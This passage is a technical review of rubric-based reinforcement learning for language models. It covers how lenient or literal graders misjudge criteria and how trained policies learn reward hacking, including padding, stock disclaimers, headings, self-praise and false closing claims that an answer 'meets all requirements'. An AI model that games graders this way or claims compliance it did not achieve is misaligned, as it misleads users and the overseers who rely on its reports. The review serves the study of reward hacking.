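In training, a criterion means whatever the grader accepts. *MetaRubric* gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer only mentions that guidelines differ by region, yet the grader marks the criterion as met.

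A mistake like this can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose the rubric has one other criterion of equal weight, "gives a usual interval between checkups", and the policy writes four answers. One asks for the location, one gives an interval, one only remarks that guidelines differ, and one does none of these. An accurate grader gives them rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the answer with the vague remark has an advantage of −1. If the grader credits the remark, that answer's advantage rises to +0.58, and the advantages of the two useful answers fall from +1 to +0.58.

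### Training with a weak grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy in medicine and in science, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) for one run in each field and a strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) for the other. Three frontier models that were not used in training checked the graders' verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of the weak grader's errors were giving answers credit for criteria they did not meet.

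To see how much of the new reward was undeserved, the team looked at criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three frontier models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

For example, if the grader starts to credit five criteria worth 30 points in total, and the three models all reject two of them worth 12 points, the rate is 40%. The results on 300 test prompts per field were as follows:

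| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures leave out credits that answers already had, so they don't show that 65% of the final medical reward was undeserved. Some of the "new" credits also reflect chance rather than learning, because answers vary between checkpoints.

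The rewards themselves are easier to interpret. In the weak medical run, the reward according to the three models rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to about 0.36 by step 450. The training grader's reward kept rising, so it gave no hint that the policy had peaked. (A measure based on the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap, did.)

HealthBench scores, which came from a separate grader, showed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter). With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Training with the weaker, looser grader therefore still raised the score, but by less, and stopping earlier would have kept more of the gain.

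More capable policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. These policies earned more reward from the three frontier models, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

*MetaRubric* trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts with GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the grader. With either grader, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. Each setting had only one run, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

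### Deleting the required content

The same researchers directly tested whether a grader's credit depends on the content a criterion requires. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the graders still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

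These numbers give a rough idea of how little incentive a loose grader leaves. The expected difference in points between an answer that has the required content and one that lacks it is:

expected gap = weight × (1 − false award rate − missed award rate)

The false award rate is how often the grader credits answers that lack the required content, and the missed award rate is how often it denies credit to answers that have it. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives the average share of a criterion's points that the policy would gain by doing what the criterion requires instead of writing about the topic without doing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the deletion test gives 1 − 0.82 − 0.069, or about 0.11. On a 10-point criterion, the policy would gain about 1 point, compared with about 2.5 points with GPT-5.4-mini.

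The real incentive is probably larger. All the answers in the test had already earned credit, so they were the kind these graders tend to reward. The test also assumes that GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content.

### Three kinds of loose reading

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases from their four runs in which the grader wrongly gave credit into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In 29.4%, it accepted the right topic or a related idea in place of the exact claim.

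The table divides these groups further. The example wordings are illustrations, and no experiment has tested whether the suggested rewordings reduce the errors.

| What the grader accepts | Share of errors | Wording that invites it | Answer that gets credit | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part of two | 32.9% | "Says that the infection is viral and that antibiotics will not help" | "This infection is viral." | Same text, with a verdict on each part and credit only if both are met |
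| Too few items | about 3% | "Lists at least three side effects" | Two side effects | "Names three or more different side effects (count them)" |
| An implied claim | 17.9% | "Makes clear that the user should not drive" | "These tablets cause drowsiness." | "Tells the user not to drive" |
| Advice without the reason | 16.6% | "Explains why the user should reduce the sedative slowly" | "Reduce the dose slowly." | "States that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms" |
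| A related idea | about 8% | "Recommends a tetanus booster" | "Check that your vaccinations are up to date." | "Recommends a tetanus booster specifically" |
| The topic alone | 21.1% | "Discusses taking ibuprofen with warfarin" | "Ask your doctor about ibuprofen and warfarin." | "States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" |

The last example differs from the others because a bare mention arguably does "discuss" the topic. Even a careful grader might credit it, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the criterion.

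The shares of errors also depend on how common each wording is, so they aren't error rates. Lists of items carry 17.9% of the weight in RubricHub's medical rubrics, yet accepting too few items accounts for only about 3% of the errors. This suggests that asking for a specific number of items is fairly safe, at least compared with joining two requirements by "and".

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from basic limitations of rubric grading. The criteria, which were the same for both graders, may also have led to the same kinds of mistakes, in which case better wording could help a strong grader too.

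### What the grader's instructions can fix

Mahmoud and colleagues had already instructed the grader, in its prompt, to credit a criterion with several parts only if the answer meets all of them. The grader's most common error was to give credit when only some parts were met, despite this instruction, so repeating it inside a criterion may not help much.

Under this prompt, as under RubricHub's, an answer needs only one of the examples that follow "such as" or "including". An author who writes "lists warning signs, including fever, confusion and a stiff neck" may want all three, but an answer that mentions only fever gets full credit, so the policy gets no extra reward for adding the other two. "Lists all of these warning signs: fever, confusion and a stiff neck" avoids the exception, although a loose grader could still accept two of the three.

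An obvious remedy for compound criteria is to split them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that graders given a compound question often focus on its most noticeable part. It replaced the question of whether a coding agent had succeeded with three narrower criteria, which covered meeting the specification, output format and signs of errors. Averaging the three gave 78.3% accuracy, while each alone gave 75.2–76.4%. These results don't show that the three criteria together are more accurate than the original compound question.

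Splitting a criterion also gives partial credit, which is undesirable when half an answer is worth nothing, as with the C7 chord. Instead, the grader could judge each part separately and a program could award the points only if every part passes, so the grader wouldn't have to combine the parts.

It is less clear whether grading each criterion in a separate call helps. *RubricEval* (2026), which tested graders on instruction-following tasks, found that they did better when they judged one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist. They also did better when they reasoned explicitly. Mahmoud and colleagues graded whole rubrics in one call, but when they tried separate calls on medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

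*MetaRubric* has the grader give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score counts, so an answer can't earn much for content it lacks. Removing these checks, along with a similar check on the whole answer, lowered the trained model's scores by 1.22 points on HealthBench's hard subset and 2.59 points on a dental imaging test. These differences are modest and come from single runs, but the method addresses the error directly.

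### Do clearer criteria bring graders closer to people?

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five graders to test whether rewording a criterion until graders agree on it removes ambiguity. They identified the parts of each rubric on which the graders disagreed most and had a language model rewrite them without showing it any human ratings.

Rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 on a test of news summaries, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting other parts in the same way had almost no effect, so the choice of parts mattered. But the graders came no closer to human experts' ratings. On HealthBench, the graders' agreement with each other and with experts did not improve.

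The graders may agree on a reading that people don't share, so their agreement is a poor test of the rewordings suggested above. Comparing their verdicts with people's is a better test. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric brought graders closer to people, though the benefit depended on the subject and the grader.

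*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a criterion, without the answer, predicts a grader's verdict better than chance, and suggests that variable and ambiguous wording is part of the reason. However, the text would predict even a perfect grader's verdicts better than chance, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, for example, the untrained model met 54.2% of style criteria by weight but only 21.1% of those that required a specific assertion.

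### When the grader is too literal

Strong graders can make the opposite mistake and read criteria too strictly. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a grader for AI assistants that carry out tasks such as checking a user's subscriptions. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it disagreed with human annotators on only 65 of 2,586 criteria. In 34 of these cases, it refused credit because of literal wording or a minor detail, and in 14 it applied a prohibition more broadly than the annotators did. Only 6 were lenient readings.

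One criterion required a report to give the next billing date for Amazon Prime as May 22, 2026. The report said "next billing May 22", and the grader gave no credit because the year was missing. Another required the assistant to recheck some figures after the user asked whether a total was complete. The user never asked, but the grader still marked the criterion as unmet.

This grader may be strict partly because it accepts a verdict only when separately verified evidence supports it. But in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, graders were also stricter than people. Three language models agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts judged that a research plan failed a criterion, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts judged that a plan met one. The researchers suspect that the models and the experts treated partly met criteria differently.

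Frontier models can also be too lenient. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required a program's output to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave credit for English output because the user had written in English. In another case, GPT-5.4 had to check whether a coding agent had merged similar software tests. It saw that some had been merged but overlooked others that were still repetitive.

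Strictness also affects how to read the exploitation rate, which treats the three frontier models as correct whenever they agree. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a score that weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the three frontier models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong grader was about as close to the experts as the frontier models that checked it, so some of the 15–28% of new credits those models rejected may have been deserved.

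Sorting the errors could not reveal such cases, because the prompt told GPT-5.4 to explain why the training grader "was fooled". The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it scored lower against the experts (76.3 and 74.5) and the drop on HealthBench doesn't depend on the three models' verdicts.

No experiment here trained a policy with an overly literal grader, but the formula for the expected gap suggests that a missed award would weaken the incentive as much as a false award does. If the grader accepts only certain phrasings, the policy gains by using them, whether or not they help the reader. It might write out the year in every date, or use "dependent rubor" where plain English would do.

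Rewording a criterion to close a loophole can lead a literal grader to reject valid responses. "Tells the user not to drive" prevents credit for a remark about drowsiness, but a literal grader might also reject "leave the car at home". Mehta and colleagues had a similar problem with a criterion that required a poem to "avoid alliteration". The grader objected to "his heart" because both words start with the same letter. They changed the criterion to refer to poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables. The grader then agreed with the author on both the original text and a version edited to reverse the correct verdict.

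### When the criterion misses the intent

A grader can apply a criterion exactly as its author meant it and still reward the wrong answer if the author took the user's request too literally, as in the file-extension example. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish" while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, which are useless to this user. A model trained on that rubric would learn to respond to the literal request and ignore its context.

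A stronger grader would only apply this rubric more reliably. Mehta and colleagues therefore have rubric writers read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria. For the Spanish learner, this might produce a criterion such as "suggests ways to refine advanced writing". Mehta and colleagues didn't test this step separately.

Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for a policy that satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but violates its intended meaning. They give two causes. Words like "helpful" are ambiguous because their meaning depends on the user's situation, and many criteria are underspecified because they name a quality without saying how to check it. They then distinguish three forms:

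- **Verbosity exploitation:** the policy pads its answers to seem complete.
- **Criterion bleeding:** the policy satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing valid requests in order to be safe.
- **Surface pattern matching:** the policy repeats key words from the rubric without doing what they describe.

Shan and Shao call this account a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. The evidence for the three forms is uneven. For padding, they cite Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, which used a strong grader and in which answers grew much longer. Their examples of criterion bleeding come mainly from safety training with general principles or separate reward models, not from rubrics written for each prompt.

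The case for surface pattern matching is the weakest. Its main evidence is Mahmoud and colleagues' list of grader errors, which shows what graders accept but doesn't show that the policy copies key words. The policy doesn't see the rubric in these experiments, so it could learn to use those words only by happening to use them and earning more reward. Many of the errors also don't fit the definition of surface pattern matching. For example, an answer that meets only one half of "A and B" fails both the literal wording and the intent, and earns its points only because the grader misread the criterion.

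## Where do caveats, headings and claims of compliance come from?

Rubric-trained models pick up habits such as adding stock reminders to see a doctor, putting bold headings on short answers, and ending with a claim that the answer meets every requirement. Some criteria explicitly require these things. In other cases, no criterion mentions the habit, but the grader gives higher scores to answers that have it. Rewording a criterion can stop a habit that the criterion requires, but it may do little about one that the grader rewards when no criterion requires it.

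### Caveats

Caveats have the clearest link to the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in the medical run with a strong grader, the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain for any type of criterion. These criteria carried 8.4% of the weight, so the rise added about 2.9 percentage points of reward, over a fifth of the gain from all presence-based criteria.

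The gain was probably so large because a disclaimer, unlike a specific fact, requires no medical knowledge. A model can include a reminder to see a doctor in almost any medical answer, and the base model already wrote such reminders fairly often.

The extra caveats did not raise the rubric-free judges' safety rating, which fell from 5.76 to 5.61. Their scale placed answers with "appropriate caveats" at the top and answers that lacked important ones in the middle, so useful caveats should have raised the rating. Perhaps the new disclaimers were too generic to help, or new errors cancelled their benefit.

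Across checkpoints, answers to the same prompt tended to be longer when they satisfied more of the disclaimer criteria. The correlation was 0.42, higher than for any other single type of criterion. But a disclaimer usually takes a sentence or two, and answers grew by almost 3,700 characters, so the disclaimers themselves can explain only a little of the growth.

The habit carried over to HealthBench prompts, which this model was not trained on. Its satisfaction of disclaimer criteria there rose from 45.4% to 56.2%. HealthBench's physicians gave these criteria 18.6% of the weight, more than twice their share in RubricHub, so doctors evidently think many caveats belong in an answer.

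A criterion's wording may decide whether a caveat has to fit the case. One HealthBench criterion requires the answer to recommend speaking to a healthcare professional "for a proper evaluation", and a stock sentence can meet it. Another requires "reasons for seeking healthcare advice, such as the risk of venous ulceration". Because of the "such as", the answer can leave out ulceration, but it must give some reason. That should make a stock sentence less likely to earn the points, though no experiment here trained a policy on both wordings.

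Caveats also spread outside medicine. Hedging language more than doubled in Zhang and colleagues' run on open-ended requests. The problem is also older than rubric rewards. According to Shan and Shao, too much optimisation in Constitutional AI led to boilerplate language and overly harsh answers. That method applied a short list of general principles to all prompts, which suggests that stock phrases can emerge without prompt-specific criteria.

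### Claims of compliance

Shan and Shao also warn that a policy may learn to write "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it. The best evidence for such a habit is in Liu and Wang's *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rubric-based rewards and tested the resulting policies on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

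One of the rewards came from Rubric-ARM, an existing system that writes a rubric for a prompt, then reads and compares two answers. After GRPO training with this reward, the policy ended 133 of its 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment. In 56 of these, it explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. It also opened 117 answers with a heading or a bold line.

Liu and Wang compared this with Rubric-RM, a similar system, and with two versions of their own reward, ReVeR. They also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO). The first three columns of numbers are counts out of 541 IFEval answers. The last column gives the failure rate on rules about capital letters in MulDimIF, another test of instruction following.

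| Training | Closing summary or self-assessment | Explicit claim of compliance | Opening heading or bold line | Capitalisation failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10 | 1 | 17 | 4% |
| ReVeR with DPO | 15–16 | 0–2 | 20–21 | 7–10% |
| ReVeR with GRPO | 15–23 | 2 | 39–43 | 4–7% |
| Rubric-RM with GRPO | 17 | 1 | 58 | 34% |
| Rubric-ARM with GRPO | 133 | 56 | 117 | 63% |

The additions made answers fail formatting tests. For example, if a user asks for a poem in lowercase and the policy writes one correctly but then adds "This poem meets all requirements," the capital T makes the whole answer fail. On IFEval's strict measure, the Rubric-ARM policy followed every instruction in 63.4% of prompts, compared with 72.1% for the base model.

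IFEval also has a loose measure, which accepts an answer if it passes after a program removes its first line, its last line or its bold and italic marks. On this measure the Rubric-ARM policy scored 75.4%, slightly above the base model's 74.5%. Most of the drop on IFEval therefore came from text that the policy put around the answer. The policy's MulDimIF score also fell, from 51.7% to 39.3%, and 228 of its 1,200 answers contained a claim of compliance, compared with 14 for the base model.

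### Does the grader reward the claim?

Liu and Wang think graders without tools are vulnerable because they can check a claim of compliance only by reading the answer. ReVeR's grader can run a short program to count words or letters, and a claim in the text doesn't change the count.

One of their examples shows how much this can matter when the wording stays nearly the same. A user asked for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. Both systems wrote a criterion requiring this. One answer contained 16 p's and the other 13. ReVeR's grader counted the p's and preferred the correct answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's grader preferred the wrong one in all three repeats, whichever answer came first, and in one explanation it wrote that only the wrong answer met the requirement.

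A grader that can't count might well rely on an answer's claims about itself. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM's grader also works by reading alone, and its policy made only one explicit claim of compliance. ReVeR differs in other ways too. It writes its rubric from the instruction alone and scores each answer separately, whereas the other two systems learned to write rubrics by contrasting good and bad answers, and they grade answers in pairs. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so chance may also have affected whether a policy learned to claim compliance.

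A more direct test would be to add the same claim to a fixed set of answers and see whether the grader's verdicts change. Ordinary tests of graders may not reveal the problem. On benchmarks where the grader picks which of two answers people prefer, Rubric-ARM was right 66.3% of the time on average and Rubric-RM 63.9%, yet training with Rubric-ARM gave the worse result.

Mahmoud and colleagues report that *AdvancedIF* had described similar behaviour, with models producing artifacts and long self-evaluations that fooled the grader, and had proposed extra criteria against it.

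The arithmetic of GRPO gives some reason to expect such a criterion to work. Liu and Wang sampled six answers per prompt. The base model closed 10 of 541 answers with a self-assessment, and at that rate a ban would distinguish between the answers in only about 11% of groups. The Rubric-ARM policy closed 133 of 541 that way, which would raise the share to about 82%. So the ban would do little at first but have more effect as the habit spread. This assumes that every answer is equally likely to contain a self-assessment and that the grader always recognises one.

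### Headings

Some headings come straight from criteria. RubricHub's red-foot rubric, for example, requires bold headings and a section with a specified title. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a policy can satisfy style criteria by writing long, heavily formatted answers. In their run, however, satisfaction of style criteria rose only from 54.2% to 59.9%, the smallest gain among the presence-based types. That category also includes criteria such as plain language, so formatting may have increased more than the average suggests.

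Headings seem to spread more easily than claims of compliance. In Liu and Wang's experiments, every policy trained with GRPO opened more answers with a heading or bold line than the base model did. Even with ReVeR, the number more than doubled, from 17 to about 40. With DPO it barely changed, probably because DPO trained on answers that the base model had already written. Both GRPO policies trained with ReVeR scored 76.0% on the strict IFEval measure, above the base model, so the added headings did little harm.

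The judges in other tests may also give higher scores to such formatting. On Arena-Hard, the Rubric-ARM policy scored 62.0 and the base model scored 52.9. Adjusting for style reduced the gain from 9.1 points to 2.5. A developer who looked only at the unadjusted score would have picked this policy as the best of the group, even though it followed exact instructions worse than the model it started from.

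### Planting a preference in the grader

In the experiments above, nobody knows exactly what the grader favours. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known preference to the reward. They call their set-up CHERRL. One grader scores the answer with the rubric as usual, and a second grader checks only whether the answer has a particular habit:

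reward = rubric score + 0.5 × h

Here h is 1 if the answer has the habit and 0 if not. The bonus is large enough that an answer with the habit gets 1.0 for earning half its rubric points, while an answer without it gets 0.8 for earning 80% of them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. They tried four preferences on each:

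- **Words:** a favoured expression, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- **Tone:** a warm or reassuring closing phrase.
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the answer is good or does what the user needs.
- **Format:** a fixed structure in three parts.

They dated the start of reward hacking to the step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and the habit was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

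| Prompts | Preference | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – |

The odds ratio measures whether a habit goes together with good answers in the first 60 steps, before hacking begins:

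odds ratio = odds of the habit in good answers ÷ odds of the habit in other answers

A good answer scores above 0.5 on the rubric. The odds of a habit are the share of answers with it divided by the share without it. If 10% of good answers and 20% of other answers contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.25, and the odds ratio is 0.44.

For each set of prompts, the policy learned habits with a higher odds ratio sooner. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because ordinary rubric training already makes a habit more frequent when it is common in good answers, so the policy earns the bonus more often. Self-praise was rarer in good answers, so the rubric score worked against it.

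Runs with other bonus sizes make this pattern look weaker than the researchers suggest. With a bonus of 0.3, the format preference on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the words preference on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), but hacking began later (step 316 against step 133). The same happened with a bonus of 1.0, where the odds ratios were 0.95 against 0.87 and hacking began at step 262 against step 70. The two sets of prompts differ in many other ways, so the ratio may be useful only for comparing habits on the same prompts.

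Some habits are also harder for the model to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each habit, it used the favoured words every time and praised itself in 95% of attempts, but followed the three-part format in only 66%. This may explain why the format spread slowly even after it had become established. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

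### Why some preferences had no effect

The policy never exploited the bonus in two of the eight settings, which were warm closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these habits were too rare on those prompts for the policy to find them in the time available. The same grader may therefore seem harmless on one set of prompts but cause problems on another.

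Longer training might have changed the result. Self-praise became established only after about 460 steps, and many published runs are shorter. The main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lasted 300 steps. Liu and Wang's GRPO runs, with 21,627 prompts at 40 per step, would have lasted about 540, which may have given the Rubric-ARM policy enough time to learn to claim compliance. Steps aren't strictly comparable between experiments, because batch sizes and learning rates differ. Still, if a model doesn't praise itself after a short run, that is only weak evidence that the grader doesn't reward self-praise.

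CHERRL doesn't show how often ordinary graders have such preferences or how strong they are. The smallest bonus the researchers tried was 0.3, almost a third of a perfect rubric score, and a real grader's preference may be weaker or less consistent. But they note that earlier work on rubric-based systems had reported self-praise and a flattering tone without any planted bonus.

### Effects beyond the training task

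Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on benchmarks that did not include the bonus. IFBench measures instruction following, and WritingBench measures general writing.

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | WritingBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench | WritingBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 4.5 | 42.8 | 4.5 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 4.4 | 47.4 | 4.1 |
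| With words bonus | 27.3 | 3.9 | 44.4 | 4.0 |
| With self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 3.9 | 36.1 | 3.3 |
| With format bonus | 27.3 | 4.0 | – | – |
| With tone bonus | – | – | 43.2 | 4.0 |

On VerInstruct, every bonus left the model worse at following instructions than it was before training. On HealthBench, the models with the words and tone bonuses lost most of the benefit of rubric training but still did slightly better than the untrained model. Adding "feel free to ask" probably does little harm to medical advice, but extra text can violate an exact instruction, as it did for the Rubric-ARM policy.

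Self-praise did the most damage on both tests. It was also less common in good answers from the start, so the bonus may have taught the policy to write worse answers in general, as well as to end them with an annoying sentence.

The losses on WritingBench show that the effects reached tasks outside the training prompts, but the bonus didn't always cause them. After HealthBench training, the score fell from 4.5 to 4.1 even without a bonus, and the words and tone bonuses lowered it by only another 0.1. Self-praise lowered it to 3.3.

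Arena-Hard gave mixed results. After VerInstruct training, the self-praise model scored 10.5 and the model trained on the rubric score alone scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some hacked answers match what the Arena-Hard judge prefers. If so, the preference isn't reliable, because after HealthBench training the self-praise model scored 8.5 and the model without a bonus scored 10.6.

### A run where answers got shorter

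Rubric training does not always add text. In the *Autorubric* run, the criteria came from experts and covered what each prompt asked for. The 33% drop in answer length is for the checkpoint at step 25, which the researchers selected because it had the best validation score of the ten they tested. Over the whole run, the answers to the training prompts first got shorter and then much longer:

| Pass over the training prompts | Average length (tokens) | Average rubric score |
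|---|---|---|
| First | 1,158 | 0.774 |
| Third | 782 | 0.825 |
| Fifth | 1,452 | 0.698 |

Scores were highest when answers were shortest, the opposite of what happened in the medical runs. The growth in answer length at the end doesn't look like a way to earn points, because the score was falling at the same time. The model's output had also become much less varied, so training had probably started to break down.

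Scores on criteria about style, phrasing and format improved the most in this run, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. So format criteria don't have to produce unwanted templates. When they reflect what the user asked for, a response can lose points for an extra heading or closing note. A medical rubric that asks for headings regardless of the question doesn't penalize unnecessary ones.

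The researchers also tested the step-25 model on IFEval. It did at least as well as the starting model on eight of nine types of instruction and gained the most, 4.5 points, on punctuation rules. The overall improvement could be chance, but a habit like the Rubric-ARM policy's would probably have lowered these scores. However, the run lasted only 50 steps, and every planted preference in CHERRL needed more than that to take hold.

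## What happens when criteria are reworded or varied during training?

A rubric that trains a policy well at first can stop working later, even if its wording stays the same. As the policy improves, more criteria become saturated, meaning that every answer meets them, so they no longer affect the update. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* that ordinary rubric training of Qwen3-8B raised the share of saturated criteria by 12.7 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard.

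Training also produces faults that no criterion covers. In an example from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same score as one without it.

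### Semantic drift

Shan and Shao use the term "semantic drift" for a change in what a criterion means during training while its text stays the same. They name three causes. The policy's answers change, so the criterion applies to different material. The policy learns to satisfy the wording but not the intent. In some systems, the grader also changes. They propose to measure drift on a frozen set of prompts and answers:

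drift at step t = 1 − correlation between the grader's scores at step t and its scores at the start

They say nobody has yet validated this measure. It also seems to miss the first two causes. If the grader and the text stay the same, the frozen answers get the same scores at every step, apart from random variation, so the measured drift stays near zero however much the policy has changed. Detecting the other causes would require fresh answers from the policy and a comparison with human verdicts or a stronger judge.

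### Rewriting the text while the points stay fixed

CoCA, a method by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, comes closest to testing wording alone. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers without the rubric and four with it. A language model then rewrites a criterion to be stricter if all eight answers satisfy it, or more lenient if none does. The points and the number of criteria stay the same. The grader judges the answers again using the rewritten criteria, and the new verdicts determine the reward. CoCA discards the rewrites after each step and starts from the original text the next time the prompt comes up.

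A penalty is stricter when its wording makes more answers trigger it. Suppose four answers all have a reward of 0.5 under a rubric with 10 positive points, and none triggers a 2-point penalty for telling the user to stop a prescribed drug. The policy learns nothing from this group. If the penalty is reworded to also cover hints that the user could stop, and one answer contains such a hint, that answer's reward falls to 0.3. Its advantage becomes −1.73, and the others get +0.58. A 1-point or 5-point penalty would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. So when the answers' rewards are otherwise equal, the reworded criterion determines the whole update, whatever its weight.

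Before the criteria were rewritten, all the answers in about 25% of the groups in the Qwen3-8B run received the same reward. Only 14% of the rewritten criteria began to distinguish between answers, but this was enough to reduce the share of such groups to about 15%.

The researchers tested the rewriting with and without CoCA's other parts, which train the policy on what it can do when it sees the rubric. LLMEval-Med is a set of Chinese clinical questions.

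| Training of Qwen3-8B | Answers sampled per prompt | HealthBench-Hard | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 4 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Fixed rubric | 8 | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Rewriting only | 8 (4 used for learning) | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| CoCA without rewriting | 8 | 43.1 | 51.0 |
| Full CoCA | 8 | 46.9 | 52.8 |

Rewriting the rubric, without the method's other parts, raised the HealthBench-Hard score by 4.4 points over a fixed rubric with four answers per prompt, but by only 0.8 points over a fixed rubric with eight answers, the number rewriting also used. On LLMEval-Med, rewriting alone did slightly worse than either fixed-rubric run. Combined with the other parts, it raised scores on the two tests by 3.8 and 1.8 points. The effect of rewriting therefore depends on the rest of the method.

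The experiment separates the effect of a criterion's wording from the effect of its weight, but not from the effect of changing what the criterion requires. For example, one stricter rewrite added a requirement to explicitly recommend repeating a screening test, which is arguably new content. In an audit, another language model judged that 94–98% of sampled rewrites kept the original intent, but a rewrite could keep the intent and still add a requirement like this one.

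Loosening a criterion can also defeat its purpose. In the same example, a criterion required the answer to ask where the user, a clinician, practises. No answer did, so CoCA loosened the criterion to accept an acknowledgement that guidelines differ by region. *MetaRubric* treats credit for almost the same remark as a grading error. CoCA gives that credit as a step towards the full requirement, which makes sense only if the policy later learns to ask the question.

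### Revising the rubric between stages

After each stage of training, MetaRubric lets a language model rewrite ambiguous criteria using the policy's recent answers. The rewrite may clarify a requirement but not add to it or weaken it. For example, "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric keeps a revision only if it brings verdicts on 20 held-out cases closer to those of a reference panel and passes a separate check of its meaning. By the end of training on HealthBench, 45.2% of the criteria had changed, and the average criterion had grown from 40.8 to 46.3 words.

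The weights change too. Criteria fall into groups by importance, and a group gains weight if the policy fails it more often than average:

new log-weight adjustment = old adjustment + 0.1 × (group's error rate − average error rate)

A group with an error rate 30 points above average gains about 3% in weight per stage. A cap limits the total increase to 20%, so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one.

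To see whether the finished rubric was simply better, the researchers trained a new policy on it from the start. The table combines this test with their other results for 4-billion-parameter models:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard accuracy | Dental imaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO, original rubric | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| MetaRubric with text and weights frozen at the start | 9.9 | 22.0 |
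| Final rubric, used from the start | 9.0 | 21.8 |
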